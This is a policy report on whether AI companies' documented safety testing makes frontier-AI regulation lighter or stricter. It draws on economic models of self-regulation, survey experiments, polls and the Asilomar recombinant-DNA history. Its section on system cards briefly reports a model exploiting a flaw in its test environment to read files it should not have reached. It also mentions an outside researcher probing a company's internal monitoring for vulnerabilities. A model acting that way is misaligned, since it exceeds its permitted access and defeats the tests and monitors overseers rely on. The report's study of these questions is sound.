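# Does documented safety testing by AI companies change how strict AI regulation becomes?

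## What counts as safety testing, and how it could make a law lighter or heavier

AI companies test their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, before releasing them. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for failures, such as a model working around its restrictions, and they publish some of what they find. Companies began this testing voluntarily. Governments have meanwhile debated and passed laws on these models, and people in those debates disagree about how much weight to give the companies' own testing.

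One common answer is that responsible firms earn lighter rules. According to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, supporters argue that voluntary cooperation promotes innovation and lets oversight change with the technology. Some bills would write this exchange into law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a February 2026 bill, would free a developer from liability for critical harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The U.S. Senate's *Rise Act*, a 2025 bill, would shield developers from civil suits over certain errors in professional use if, among other conditions, they published a model card (a public description of the model) before deployment. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), California's SB 813 would have offered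 some legal protection to companies that opted into outside certification, but it stalled that year.

The other answer is that voluntary safety work mostly delays the rules people need. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a memo from an American think tank, grants that most AI labs are responsible and cooperative, but objects that they submit models for government testing by choice and "can walk away at any time". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, does this testing. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* places exclusive self-regulation, in which firms set their own limits without legal force, somewhere between "naïveté and hubris". In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*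 (Basu, 2026) summed up their terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Safety testing might make a law lighter or heavier, change its form but not its strictness, or have no effect.

### A test, a system card and a safety framework

In a simple pre-release test, testers pick a worrying ability, measure how well people do, set a score that would matter, and run the model. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test is a set of multiple-choice questions about viruses, many of them based on images. Human experts score 0.221 on average, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, treats any score at or above that as notable. Its model Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated September 1. A model that refuses to answer looks weaker than it is, so Anthropic used a version with the safeguards removed for several tests of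 this kind.

Beating experts on a quiz does not show that a model can help someone grow a virus, and nobody bases a decision on one score. Anthropic also had specialists try to plan attacks with the model's help and rate how useful it was. It considered the results together and treated the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. Such decisions involve a good deal of judgement. Another test asks a model to design DNA that gets past gene-synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic wrote that it increasingly doubts the scores are a meaningful proxy for biology that would work, and that it plans to drop the test.

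A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, describing its abilities, test results and safeguards. The September card runs to more than 200 pages. It covers weapons, hacking, the model's honesty, its behaviour when it acts on its own, and ordinary performance at coding and science. It includes some unflattering results, such as an outside tester seeing the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached.

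What a company does about a bad test result depends on its safety framework, a separate document that sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks differ, so two companies could get the same score and be committed to quite different responses. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards on deployment. Nine set capability thresholds, the points at which an ability becomes dangerous enough to require new protections, and eight include conditions for halting development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists other differences in how often companies test, where they draw the tiers of risk, and whether the last resort is a pause or deleting the model.

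### Promised, reported and checked

People often use "safety testing" to mean any of several things, and what a legislator could learn from a company's testing depends a lot on which kind it is.

A company may have only promised to test. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Companies face no penalty for breaking these promises, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out, so a company can sign and then do only part of the work, or do it in a way nobody can verify.

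A company may run the tests and report the results itself, as Anthropic did for most of the tests in its September card. Such results are hard for outsiders to check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by a Norwegian research centre, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in an earlier card, because they depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It also found that Anthropic had disclosed some declines in safety only further into the text, under a reassuring headline.

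An outsider may also have checked the company's testing. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls self-reporting the only accountability mechanism behind the companies' voluntary commitments. That seems a little too strong, since METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But these checks happen only with the company's permission. The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on companies' permission. Rost notes that it cannot compel access to a model or block a release, and that companies can stop cooperating at any time.

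In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification, which means confirming that a particular claim is true, from evaluation, which means measuring the properties of a model or a company. The audits they want do both, with deep access to non-public information. They grade audits on four levels by how little the auditor has to take on trust. They place the best current practice on the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

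In this report, documented safety testing means tests that a developer runs or pays for and records in a form outsiders can read. A promise alone does not meet this definition, while an independent audit goes beyond it because a body the developer does not control does the checking.

### What makes a law strict

Stringency is how much a rule demands. It has five features: whom the rule covers, what it requires, who checks, what the penalty is, and when it applies.

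A federal bill that Roll Call described in June 2026 would require large developers to publish frameworks covering catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Which developers a law covers is a separate choice, and often a technical one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), in a draft from July, classes a model as frontier if its training, including later modifications, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A higher threshold would apply the same duties to fewer companies.

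Who checks a model's safety can matter as much as whether the law requires a check. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this arrangement leaves no qualified outsider able to catch a mistake.

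How strict a law is depends partly on timing. A duty can keep a model off the market only if it applies before release, because a later one can only punish or repair. Legislators can also soften a law without changing its substance by delaying its start date, as the EU did with key obligations in its AI Act.

These features can move in opposite directions. A new law might cover more companies but fine them less, so whether it is stricter depends on which feature you compare.

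### A ladder of duties

A rough scale for the second feature, what the law requires, still helps in comparing cases. The scale below is this reference's own, and no legislature uses it.

| Rung | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a policy | Write a safety framework, make it public and follow it | California's SB 53 |
| 2. Report results | Disclose test results or serious incidents | SB 53's duty to report incidents |
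| 3. Independent audit | Let an outside body check its tests or conduct | The federal bill with verification organisations |
| 4. Permission before release | Wait for approval, and hold back a model that fails | Third Way's proposal for mandatory vetting |

Other publications describe a similar range. The options in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and influential paper, run from voluntary standards and certification, through regulators that can impose penalties, to a licence for developing or deploying a model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has separate indicators for company commitments, assessment before deployment, independent verification, and approval or licensing.

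The ladder leaves out penalties and coverage, so an unenforced requirement on a high rung may burden a company less than a low-rung requirement backed by heavy fines. It also leaves out pressure that never becomes a statute. In June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress interprets the limited launch as the effect the controls were intended to have on developers. If so, companies were close to the top rung in practice, although the law required much less.

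### Five routes from testing to law

The first common answer relies on *forestalling*, in which companies restrain themselves, the demand for a law weakens, and legislators pass a lighter one or none. It is fairly clear that companies try this. *AI loyalty* (2020) observes that industries have taken up self-regulation largely in response to public criticism and to head off pending rules, and that critics often call the result half-hearted. It is less clear whether forestalling works. A formal model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) finds that pledges can replace blanket rules, but only with sanctions for those who break them, which most AI pledges lack.

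*Provoking*, by contrast, makes rules heavier. When testing is missing or fails and harm follows, demand for a law grows. Brundage and colleagues note that in many cases rigorous oversight of products such as cars, aircraft and food began only after major disasters.

Tests can also *reveal a danger* that lawmakers did not know about. A careful company may then bring regulation on itself, because its own report supplies the evidence. Such a discovery usually adds pressure for heavier rules, while a reassuring result gives opponents of a law something to cite. The pressure can be weak. Concerns about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos preceded the June 2026 executive order, but CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* judged that they had done very little to change the administration's overall approach. The final order was lighter than an earlier draft.

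Company testing can also show that a legal requirement is *feasible*. Once several companies run a test, it is hard for any of them to argue that a law requiring it would be impossible to obey. *Frontier AI Regulation* expected self-regulation to build some of the infrastructure for formal rules in this way. This makes for stricter laws, but probably only up to the level of current practice, because a test that no company has tried can easily look unreasonable. Most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the labs that build them, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, so legislators learn what is possible largely from the firms they mean to regulate.

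Last, company practice can supply the text of the law, which is called *codification*. METR sets extracts from company frameworks beside SB 53, which requires companies to publish a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, much like those companies had already been writing. In the EU, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the AI Act relies unusually heavily on standards and codes that industry helps to write. Codification makes rules heavier because breaking a commitment that was once voluntary now breaks the law. But the rules may still be lighter than if a legislature had written them from scratch. SB 53, for example, requires companies to describe their thresholds but lets them choose what those thresholds are. The possibility of lighter rules is one reason critics suspect regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the firms they cover.

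### Why cause is hard to show

If places with more safety testing turned out to have stricter laws, the laws could easily have caused the testing. Anthropic brings in outside testers as part of a compliance framework that it wrote to meet legal regimes including California's law and the EU's code of practice, so some of the record in its 2026 system card is a product of regulation. If companies also test more whenever they expect a bill, testing will tend to precede strict laws even if it had no influence on them. A simple comparison could make testing look like the cause of strict laws even if it had softened them.

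Growing model abilities also make the effect of testing hard to isolate. When a model beats experts at virology, its developer has a reason to test it and legislators have a reason to act, even if neither influences the other. Abilities, testing and lawmaking have all grown since 2023, in a handful of companies and jurisdictions, and there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Rost faces a similar difficulty in comparing six systems of AI oversight, and concludes that six cases can support a pattern but not a causal claim.

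Codification is the easiest route to detect, because researchers can compare two dated texts. If a test result revealed a danger, officials may cite it, and the order of events can at least rule out the result as a cause of the law. Forestalling is much harder to detect, because it leaves a law weaker than it would have been or prevents one from passing. The best evidence would be a bill that became weaker between drafts while its sponsors pointed to what companies were already doing. Survey experiments can measure part of this effect by randomly varying what people read about a company's conduct and asking how much regulation they want, though the respondents are not the people who write the laws.

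## What models and experiments say about voluntary restraint and the demand for law

Economists have formally modeled forestalling, mostly in polluting industries, and social scientists have tested the idea in survey experiments. The results conflict, and seem to depend a good deal on how far the proposed law goes beyond what companies already do.

### How much restraint heads off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that the public has to work to get a law. Even when most people agree, they have to follow the issue, join groups, raise money and press legislators. Firms can take advantage of this by restraining themselves enough that a law would add too little to be worth campaigning for.

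In a simplified version of the model, the firms first choose how much to restrain themselves. The public sees their choice and decides whether to organise for a law. Organising takes effort but secures the law, while a public that does not organise keeps whatever restraint the firms offered. The firms anticipate this, so they offer just enough restraint to make a campaign not worth the effort.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would be worth 100 to the public and organising a campaign for it would cost 30. A successful campaign would leave the public with a net gain of 70, so firms need only offer voluntary measures worth 70 to prevent one. If a scandal then makes people angry and attentive, the cost of organising might fall to 10. A campaign would now leave the public with 90, and the firms would have to raise their offer to 90 or face the law.

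The general rule is that voluntary measures must be worth at least the value of the law minus the cost of organising.

| Situation | Value of a law | Cost of organising | Voluntary measures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| After a scandal | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Public too scattered to organise | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A test reveals a new danger | 150 | 30 | 120 |

Economists already had models in which an established firm keeps a competitor out of its market, usually by making entry unprofitable. Here the possible entrant is the public and the market is politics, and the firms keep the public out by making it better off. If each unit of benefit costs the firms one unit to provide, self-restraint saves them 30 before the scandal and 10 after it. In both cases the saving equals the public's cost of organising, so the firms gain nothing by acting first when organising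 is free.

On this account, forestalling need not hurt anyone. The public ends up with 70 either way, and nobody has to spend 30 on a campaign. But this holds only if the measures are worth 70 and the public can tell that they are.

The last row of the table matters most for AI. A factory that cuts its emissions removes some of the harm, but a safety test only measures a danger. If a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, and the public comes to value a law at 150, the company's own testing has raised the voluntary restraint needed to head off that law from 70 to 120. Testing can forestall a law only through reassuring results or through the safeguards the company adds after a bad one.

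Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as an indicator of the threat of regulation. They found that a growing threat led firms to release less. This supports the first half of the model, in which firms restrain themselves because they fear a law. AI companies may likewise test more ahead of a bill. The second half of the model needs different evidence, because the finding doesn't show whether the lower releases affected later laws.

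The arithmetic treats the firms as one, which makes forestalling a law look easier than it is. If no law passes, every firm benefits, including any that did nothing. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the effort to the others, and the total can easily fall short of 70.

### When restraint invites a stricter law

A company that does more than the law requires may make a stricter law more likely, and may do so on purpose. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) describes a government that wants to require a cleaner technology only if it is cheap, but does not know the cost. Two competing firms do know the cost, and one is better at using the technology than the other.

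At first the government suspects that the technology costs too much, so it doesn't require the firms to use it. The better firm adopts it anyway, typically at a loss, because its rival still uses the cheap, dirty one. The government concludes from this that the technology is probably affordable, since the firm would be unlikely to take a large loss without expecting to gain from it. It then requires both firms to use the technology. The rival's costs rise by more, the better firm takes some of its business, and the extra profit repays the earlier loss.

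One of Denicolò's numerical examples, rescaled here so that each firm earns 100 before any rule, compares a cheap technology with an expensive one. If the technology is cheap, the better firm can adopt it early at no cost, and a law then raises its profit to 156 and cuts its rival's to 25. If the technology is expensive, a law still raises the better firm's profit, to 127, and cuts the rival's to 14. The better firm wants the law in either case, so the government learns nothing from the firm's claim that compliance is easy. Early adoption is more informative because adopting the expensive technology early would cut the firm's profit to 56, a sacrifice of 44 for a later gain of 27. Bluffing this way pays only if the period after the law counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the period before it.

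When the future does count for that much, the firm will sometimes bluff by adopting early even though its costs are high. Suppose the government starts out 20% confident that the technology is cheap and would regulate if it were more than 50% confident. The model then has an equilibrium in which a firm with high costs adopts early one time in four. Seeing early adoption raises the government's confidence to exactly 50%, which leaves it undecided about regulating. Some of the resulting laws are mistakes, because they require a technology that costs more than it is worth.

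Denicolò calls the model's conditions restrictive. The better firm must gain from the law even though its own costs rise, and it must care enough about profits after the law passes. The law must also be worthwhile only when compliance is cheap, and the government must start out too pessimistic about compliance costs to act. Denicolò presents the model as a complement to forestalling that explains some cases but not others.

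For AI, this is a more precise version of the idea that company testing shows a legal requirement is feasible. A developer with a large testing team would benefit from a law requiring a demanding test if smaller rivals found it harder to run. In another of Denicolò's examples, the rival has not yet entered the market, and the law keeps it out.

Past cases often fit both models. Denicolò points to ample evidence that firms exceed the rules shortly before governments tighten them, for example before the US appliance-efficiency law of 1987 and the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. The firms may have invited those laws. They may equally have tried to forestall them and failed, got milder laws than they would otherwise have faced, or prepared for laws they saw coming. Firms' preferences can help distinguish the models, because a firm trying to forestall a law would most like it never to pass,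 whereas a firm that is signalling may lobby for it. When California brought in stricter gasoline rules in 1992, the industry association strongly opposed them, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them.

Self-regulation can also change when a law arrives. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model the interaction between firms, a regulator and activists who can call a boycott. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A regulator might hold off if it thinks a firm will soon act on its own. Delay makes regulation less strict in effect, especially in frontier AI, where several generations of models come out in three years.

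In Egorov and Harstad's model, firms without an active regulator restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and activists gain from being able to apply this pressure. When a regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to keep public regulation away, and the same kind of activism helps the firms and harms the activists. Egorov and Harstad think their model fits the contrast between the United States, which has more activism and self-regulation, and Europe, where public regulation is still more common.

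### Pledges in a race to build AI

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues model AI development as a race between two developers. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. In the main examples, skipping them makes a developer one and a half times as fast. The first to finish, after about 100 rounds, wins a prize much larger than anything it earned on the way. But a developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

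At these speeds, if the chance of disaster is below 33%, both developers do better by skipping precautions, because finishing sooner outweighs the risk. If it is above 78%, self-interest makes both of them careful. Between those values, both would be better off careful, but the race makes them reckless. At a risk of 50%, for example, two reckless developers each earn about three quarters of what two careful ones would, after allowing for the time they save. But a reckless developer facing a careful one always finishes first, and despite a 50% chance of losing everything, it can expect about one and a half times what it would get if both were careful.

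A regulator that punishes every skipped precaution can improve outcomes when the risk is in the middle range, but it also slows down useful work when the risk is low, which the paper calls over-regulation. In principle, the regulator could punish only when the risk is high enough to justify it. But early in a technology's life nobody knows the risk that precisely, and by the time they do, it may be too late to change course.

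Voluntary pledges are the paper's solution to this problem. Before the race, the two developers can agree to take precautions, and the agreement holds only if both join. A developer that stays out can skip precautions without punishment. If a developer joins and then breaks the pledge, its rival or an outside institution imposes a penalty that slows it down. In the simulations, most developers stay out and skip precautions when the risk is low. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, developers that pledge, keep their word and punish those that don't come to dominate. At higher risks, developers take precautions without any pledge.

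The scheme works much less well without a reasonably strong penalty for cheating. If punishing a cheat hurts the punisher nearly as much as the cheat, some developers make the pledge but skip the precautions. A pledge with a penalty for breaking it is already quite close to a law, as the paper acknowledges.

The model has no legislature, so it cannot show that pledges lead to lighter laws. It shows that, given its assumptions, a rule companies opt into could do better than a blanket rule. But it assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it, which is hard to accept for frontier AI. If a disaster also hurt people outside the race, the risk would stop being worth taking overall at some level below 33%, possibly far below, and some of what the paper counts as over-regulation would be prudent. As more developers join the race, the range in which self-interest alone keeps everyone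 careful also disappears.

### What people want after hearing about voluntary programmes

All of these models assume something about how people respond when firms restrain themselves. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental rules, respond to firms' voluntary environmental programmes. The conservation group Audubon helped them study the activists. The experiments covered six environmental issues, and one of the possible laws was a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

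Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

The result for officials is especially useful because they have more say over rules than ordinary respondents do. Activists matter because they do much of the work of organising, so a campaign may never start if a modest programme satisfies them. Even people who work on an issue apparently did not discount a modest offer enough to cancel the effect.

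The earlier arithmetic can also explain the effect of full participation. A programme worth 70 when the whole industry joins might be worth only 35 if firms with half the output stay out. A law would then add 65, more than the 30 it costs to organise. Malhotra and colleagues describe their results as evidence of a little-studied source of corporate power that also has limits. A company probably cannot forestall much regulation if its rivals refuse to follow.

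An experiment of this kind still measures what people want shortly after reading a description. In a real dispute, opponents of the industry would tell people that the programme was too weak, and a year later people might learn that some members had ignored it. Either could shrink the effect.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, describe two opposite ways people may respond when a company changes its practices. They may decide that the private sector is handling the problem, or they may notice the problem for the first time and conclude that it calls for regulation. One example, from the American Bar Foundation's description of research on the same question, *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, is whether McDonald's customers become more willing to support a law against cages if the company stops selling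 eggs from caged hens.

Dana and Nadler ran two studies on politically contested practices, a category in which they include cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. They found that when companies announce a change in practice, public support for a law requiring it can rise. The effect differed with people's political orientation, so the same announcement may raise some voters' support for a bill but have little effect on others, or even reduce their support. They suggest that legislators could use companies' endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

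These results may not contradict those of Malhotra and colleagues, who asked about rules much stricter than what the firms were doing, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice a company had adopted. Both effects could occur in the same person. For example, a restaurant chain that goes cage-free may make a ban on cages look reasonable and a ban on egg farming look excessive.

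The number of firms that have acted probably also matters. When one well-known company acts alone, it shows that the change is possible, but most of the industry still hasn't made it, which is a good argument for a law. Once every firm has acted, a law requiring the same thing adds less.

If this is right, company safety testing should make it easier to pass laws that require about what companies already do, and harder to pass laws that go well beyond it. For example, published safety frameworks would help a law requiring such frameworks to pass, but make it harder to pass one requiring permission before release. This is a conjecture, because the experiments differed in their topics and respondents as well as in the laws they covered. A proper test would ask the same people about both kinds of law.

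Regulators can react differently from voters. Dana and Nadler cite 2016 work by Lyon and Maxwell in which regulators, who have some choice in how strictly they enforce a rule, demand more from firms that have presented themselves as environmentally responsible. An AI company with an unusually detailed system card could also face greater demands, since the card gives an enforcement agency much more to ask about than a rival's thin one.

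### From plastic packaging to frontier models

No experiment seems to have tested these effects for AI companies by telling some people about the companies' safety testing and then asking everyone how strict the law should be. The most similar in design is a small experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), though its subject is rather different. Participants imagined working at a tech company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience, meaning that it could feel things. Some then read that the company had safeguards against the model suffering, some that it had none, and some read nothing more.

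In the public sample, 34% of those who read only the basic scenario chose one of the two lowest answers on a scale from opposition to support, compared with 60% of those who also read that there were no safeguards and 30% of those who read that there were. Learning that the company had no safeguards thus changed people's answers much more than learning that it had them. Perhaps people already assume that a company has some safeguards, so hearing about them adds little. If they think the same way about safety testing, a missing or failed test would raise the chance of a law more than a completed test would lower it. However, the scenario concerned an employee's view of a machine that might suffer, so it is weak evidence about voters and testing laws.

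There are two other reasons to expect a smaller forestalling effect in AI than in the environmental experiments. First, most people can picture less plastic packaging and see it in a shop, but few can judge whether a virology test was a good one. Second, people may doubt, with some reason, that companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored sixteen companies on their public record and found that they had met 52% of the rubric on average. If the public discounts promises by half, measures that would be worth 70 count for 35, and campaigning for a law becomes worthwhile again.

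Documented testing could help companies forestall regulation, because it gives outsiders some reason to discount their promises less. An independent audit should help more. This effect applies most to the companies that publish the most.

In other ways AI companies are better placed than most industries. Only a handful of firms build frontier models, so all of them could join a programme fairly easily. The voluntary standards that the heads of the largest AI companies signed in September 2026 come close to the industry-wide kind that had the most effect on respondents. The subject is also technical, which makes it harder for people outside the field to organise.

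Trust in the companies might also affect support for regulation, but the evidence conflicts. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that in most of its statistical models, people who trusted the industry more were less supportive of both soft and strong regulation, as one would expect if trust weakens the demand for law. The result depended on whether the model also accounted for how risky people thought AI was. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July study of seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. It found more support among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it.

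Neither finding shows the effect of trust, since trusting people differ from others in many ways. But if the second finding is closer to the truth, companies have less to gain from looking trustworthy than from making AI look less dangerous, and their test reports can easily make it look more dangerous.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* also included an experiment, but on a different question. Respondents compared packages of rules whose features varied at random, to show which features they preferred. On average they favoured safety over innovation and government authority over private authority. The preference for government was clear for AI in policing but absent for AI in the workplace. It also varied by country, with respondents in Brazil slightly preferring self-regulation by technology firms and those in India and South Africa showing no significant preference either way. A forestalling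 strategy that fails in one country might therefore be more likely to succeed in another.

### What the polls can and cannot measure

American voters supported mandatory AI rules by large margins in a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stronger AI policy. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. They also preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, according to *The AI Safety Majority*, the institute's summary of the same poll.

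*What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, by the polling firm Verasight, reports a survey of more than 1,600 Americans taken during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. It found that 89% of adults would require companies to disclose their safety tests. The leading companies already do something close to this, so their practice should make such a law easier to pass.

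People were much less sure about the companies themselves. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% said the regulations AI companies have proposed for their own industry are mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% said they are mainly designed to protect the public, 15% saw equal parts of both, and 33% did not know enough to say. When asked who they trusted more to determine whether a model is safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

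Such suspicion could weaken the effect that Dana and Nadler found, because a company's endorsement helps a bill only if people think the company means it. It could also make it harder for companies to forestall regulation. But a third of people had no view of the companies' proposals and more than half had no view on whom to trust, so these opinions could change quickly with the next major news story.

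These polls cannot show whether voluntary testing has reduced the demand for law, because they have no comparison group. Everyone who answered lives in a country where the leading companies test their models and publish results. If no company had tested its models, the share who want required review might have been 80% instead of 65%, or it might have been 50% because fewer people would have heard of the dangers.

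Answering a poll also takes little effort. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, whether a law passes depends on how the gain from it compares with the cost of organising, and a poll about preferences measures at most the gain. Nearly everyone might want mandatory disclosure without caring enough to call a legislator, so years could go by without a law.

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was to build it under no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was the same data centre with mandatory safeguards. This drop resembles the result of the environmental experiments, in which modest programmes reduced the demand for severe rules. But the safeguards in the poll were legally required, so it is still unclear whether a company's voluntary promise would have reduced support for the ban as much.

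## Two earlier industries: gene splicing in the 1970s and the Boeing 737 MAX

Polls and experiments measure what people say they want, so this section looks at what legislators did in two past disputes that ended in opposite ways. In the 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another and publicly restrained their own research, and Congress never passed a law on it. Four decades later, Boeing did much of the safety checking on its own new airliner, and Congress tightened the law after two of the planes crashed.

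Carelessness roughly explains why Boeing lost some of its freedom, but it is much less clear that restraint kept the gene-splicing biologists free. The bills in Congress came after their restraint, and quite possibly because of it.

### A pause the scientists called themselves

The new technique produced recombinant DNA, DNA joined from different sources. Researchers often copied it inside E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some wanted to use DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. Nobody knew whether a modified strain could escape from a laboratory and spread.

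In July 1974 a small committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, to write guidelines, and it called an international meeting.

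About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told them that some regulation was coming whatever they decided. One lawyer explained how an injured laboratory worker might sue, and suggested that the secretary of labor could end up with the final say over their experiments. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. Fredrickson became director of the NIH a few months after the meeting, so he was not a neutral historian, but his account fits the economists' picture of people restraining themselves because they fear a law.

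The next day the scientists voted that work should resume with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. Four or five voted against, including the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had warned earlier in the week that detailed recommendations might become legislation. Within a day of the vote, a new NIH committee adopted the meeting's statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

The full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. They sorted experiments by estimated hazard and required both physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, the highest of which required airlocks and protective clothing. Biological containment meant using strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

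The guidelines had no force of law, but a scientist who ignored them could lose NIH funding. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by then the purely voluntary Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists" and critics in several towns were threatening to seek local rules or bans. So within sixteen months, even a small profession that had written its own rules needed a penalty to back them up.

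### Cambridge and Congress take an interest

Demand for regulation did not fall after Asilomar, as it should have if the scientists' restraint had reassured people. Their caution instead drew lawmakers' attention to the danger. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the scientists left thinking they had calmed public fear when they had only increased it. Newspapers that had paid little attention began running alarming headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months later.

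The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began when Harvard planned a laboratory at the second-highest containment level. The university announced a public meeting about it in a newspaper's classified section, in a notice that did not mention recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how some of Harvard's own biologists objected, a local paper ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up the cause. Vellucci had long picked fights with the university, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. But he also asked why a dense city was the right place for such work, and the dean of Harvard's school of public health admitted some sympathy with his position.

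The city council imposed a three-month moratorium in the summer of 1976 and later extended it by four months. It appointed a review board of citizens, including clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood organisers. The board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions, and in February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that Time described as only slightly stricter than those guidelines. The council had turned the scientists' guidelines into local law, much as Lederberg had feared, but it kept most of their wording.

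Congress considered going further, and members introduced about a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, many of which would have extended the guidelines to private companies. *Germ-Line Editing and Congressional Reaction* (2017) describes proposals for licences, fines of up to $50,000 and, in some cases, prison. Kennedy's Senate bill attracted the most opposition. It provided for licences, inspectors and fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile account from the time. Opponents also complained that non-biologists would hold six of the eleven seats on a national commission, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*.

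Two of these bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through committee. Neither reached the floor, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982).

### What stopped the bills

The scientists' restraint cannot be the whole explanation, because it did not prevent the bills in the first place. It may have prevented harsher ones, but there is no good way to tell.

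New evidence about the risk had more effect. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss had been among the most worried people at Asilomar and had argued for tighter limits than Berg's committee wanted. By April 1977 he was writing to the NIH with evidence for relaxing the guidelines. Participants at a workshop that June judged it very unlikely that the standard laboratory strain of E. coli could cause an epidemic. Curtiss's change of mind deserves some weight because he had earlier been worried enough to stop some of his own experiments.

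A letter from August 1978 shows the effect on one legislator. Cranston (1978), a senator on the committee that had approved Kennedy's bill, wrote that, given the experience of the past few years, "the complex regulatory structure we had originally suggested is not necessary". He had some reason to be agreeable, since he was replying to concerns Lederberg had raised with him. But the House bill and Kennedy's own amendment also had much less regulatory machinery than the Senate committee's original bill.

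Cranston accepted the lighter versions because the research looked safer, and he gave the scientists no credit for good conduct. He still wanted some way to apply the guidelines to private companies.

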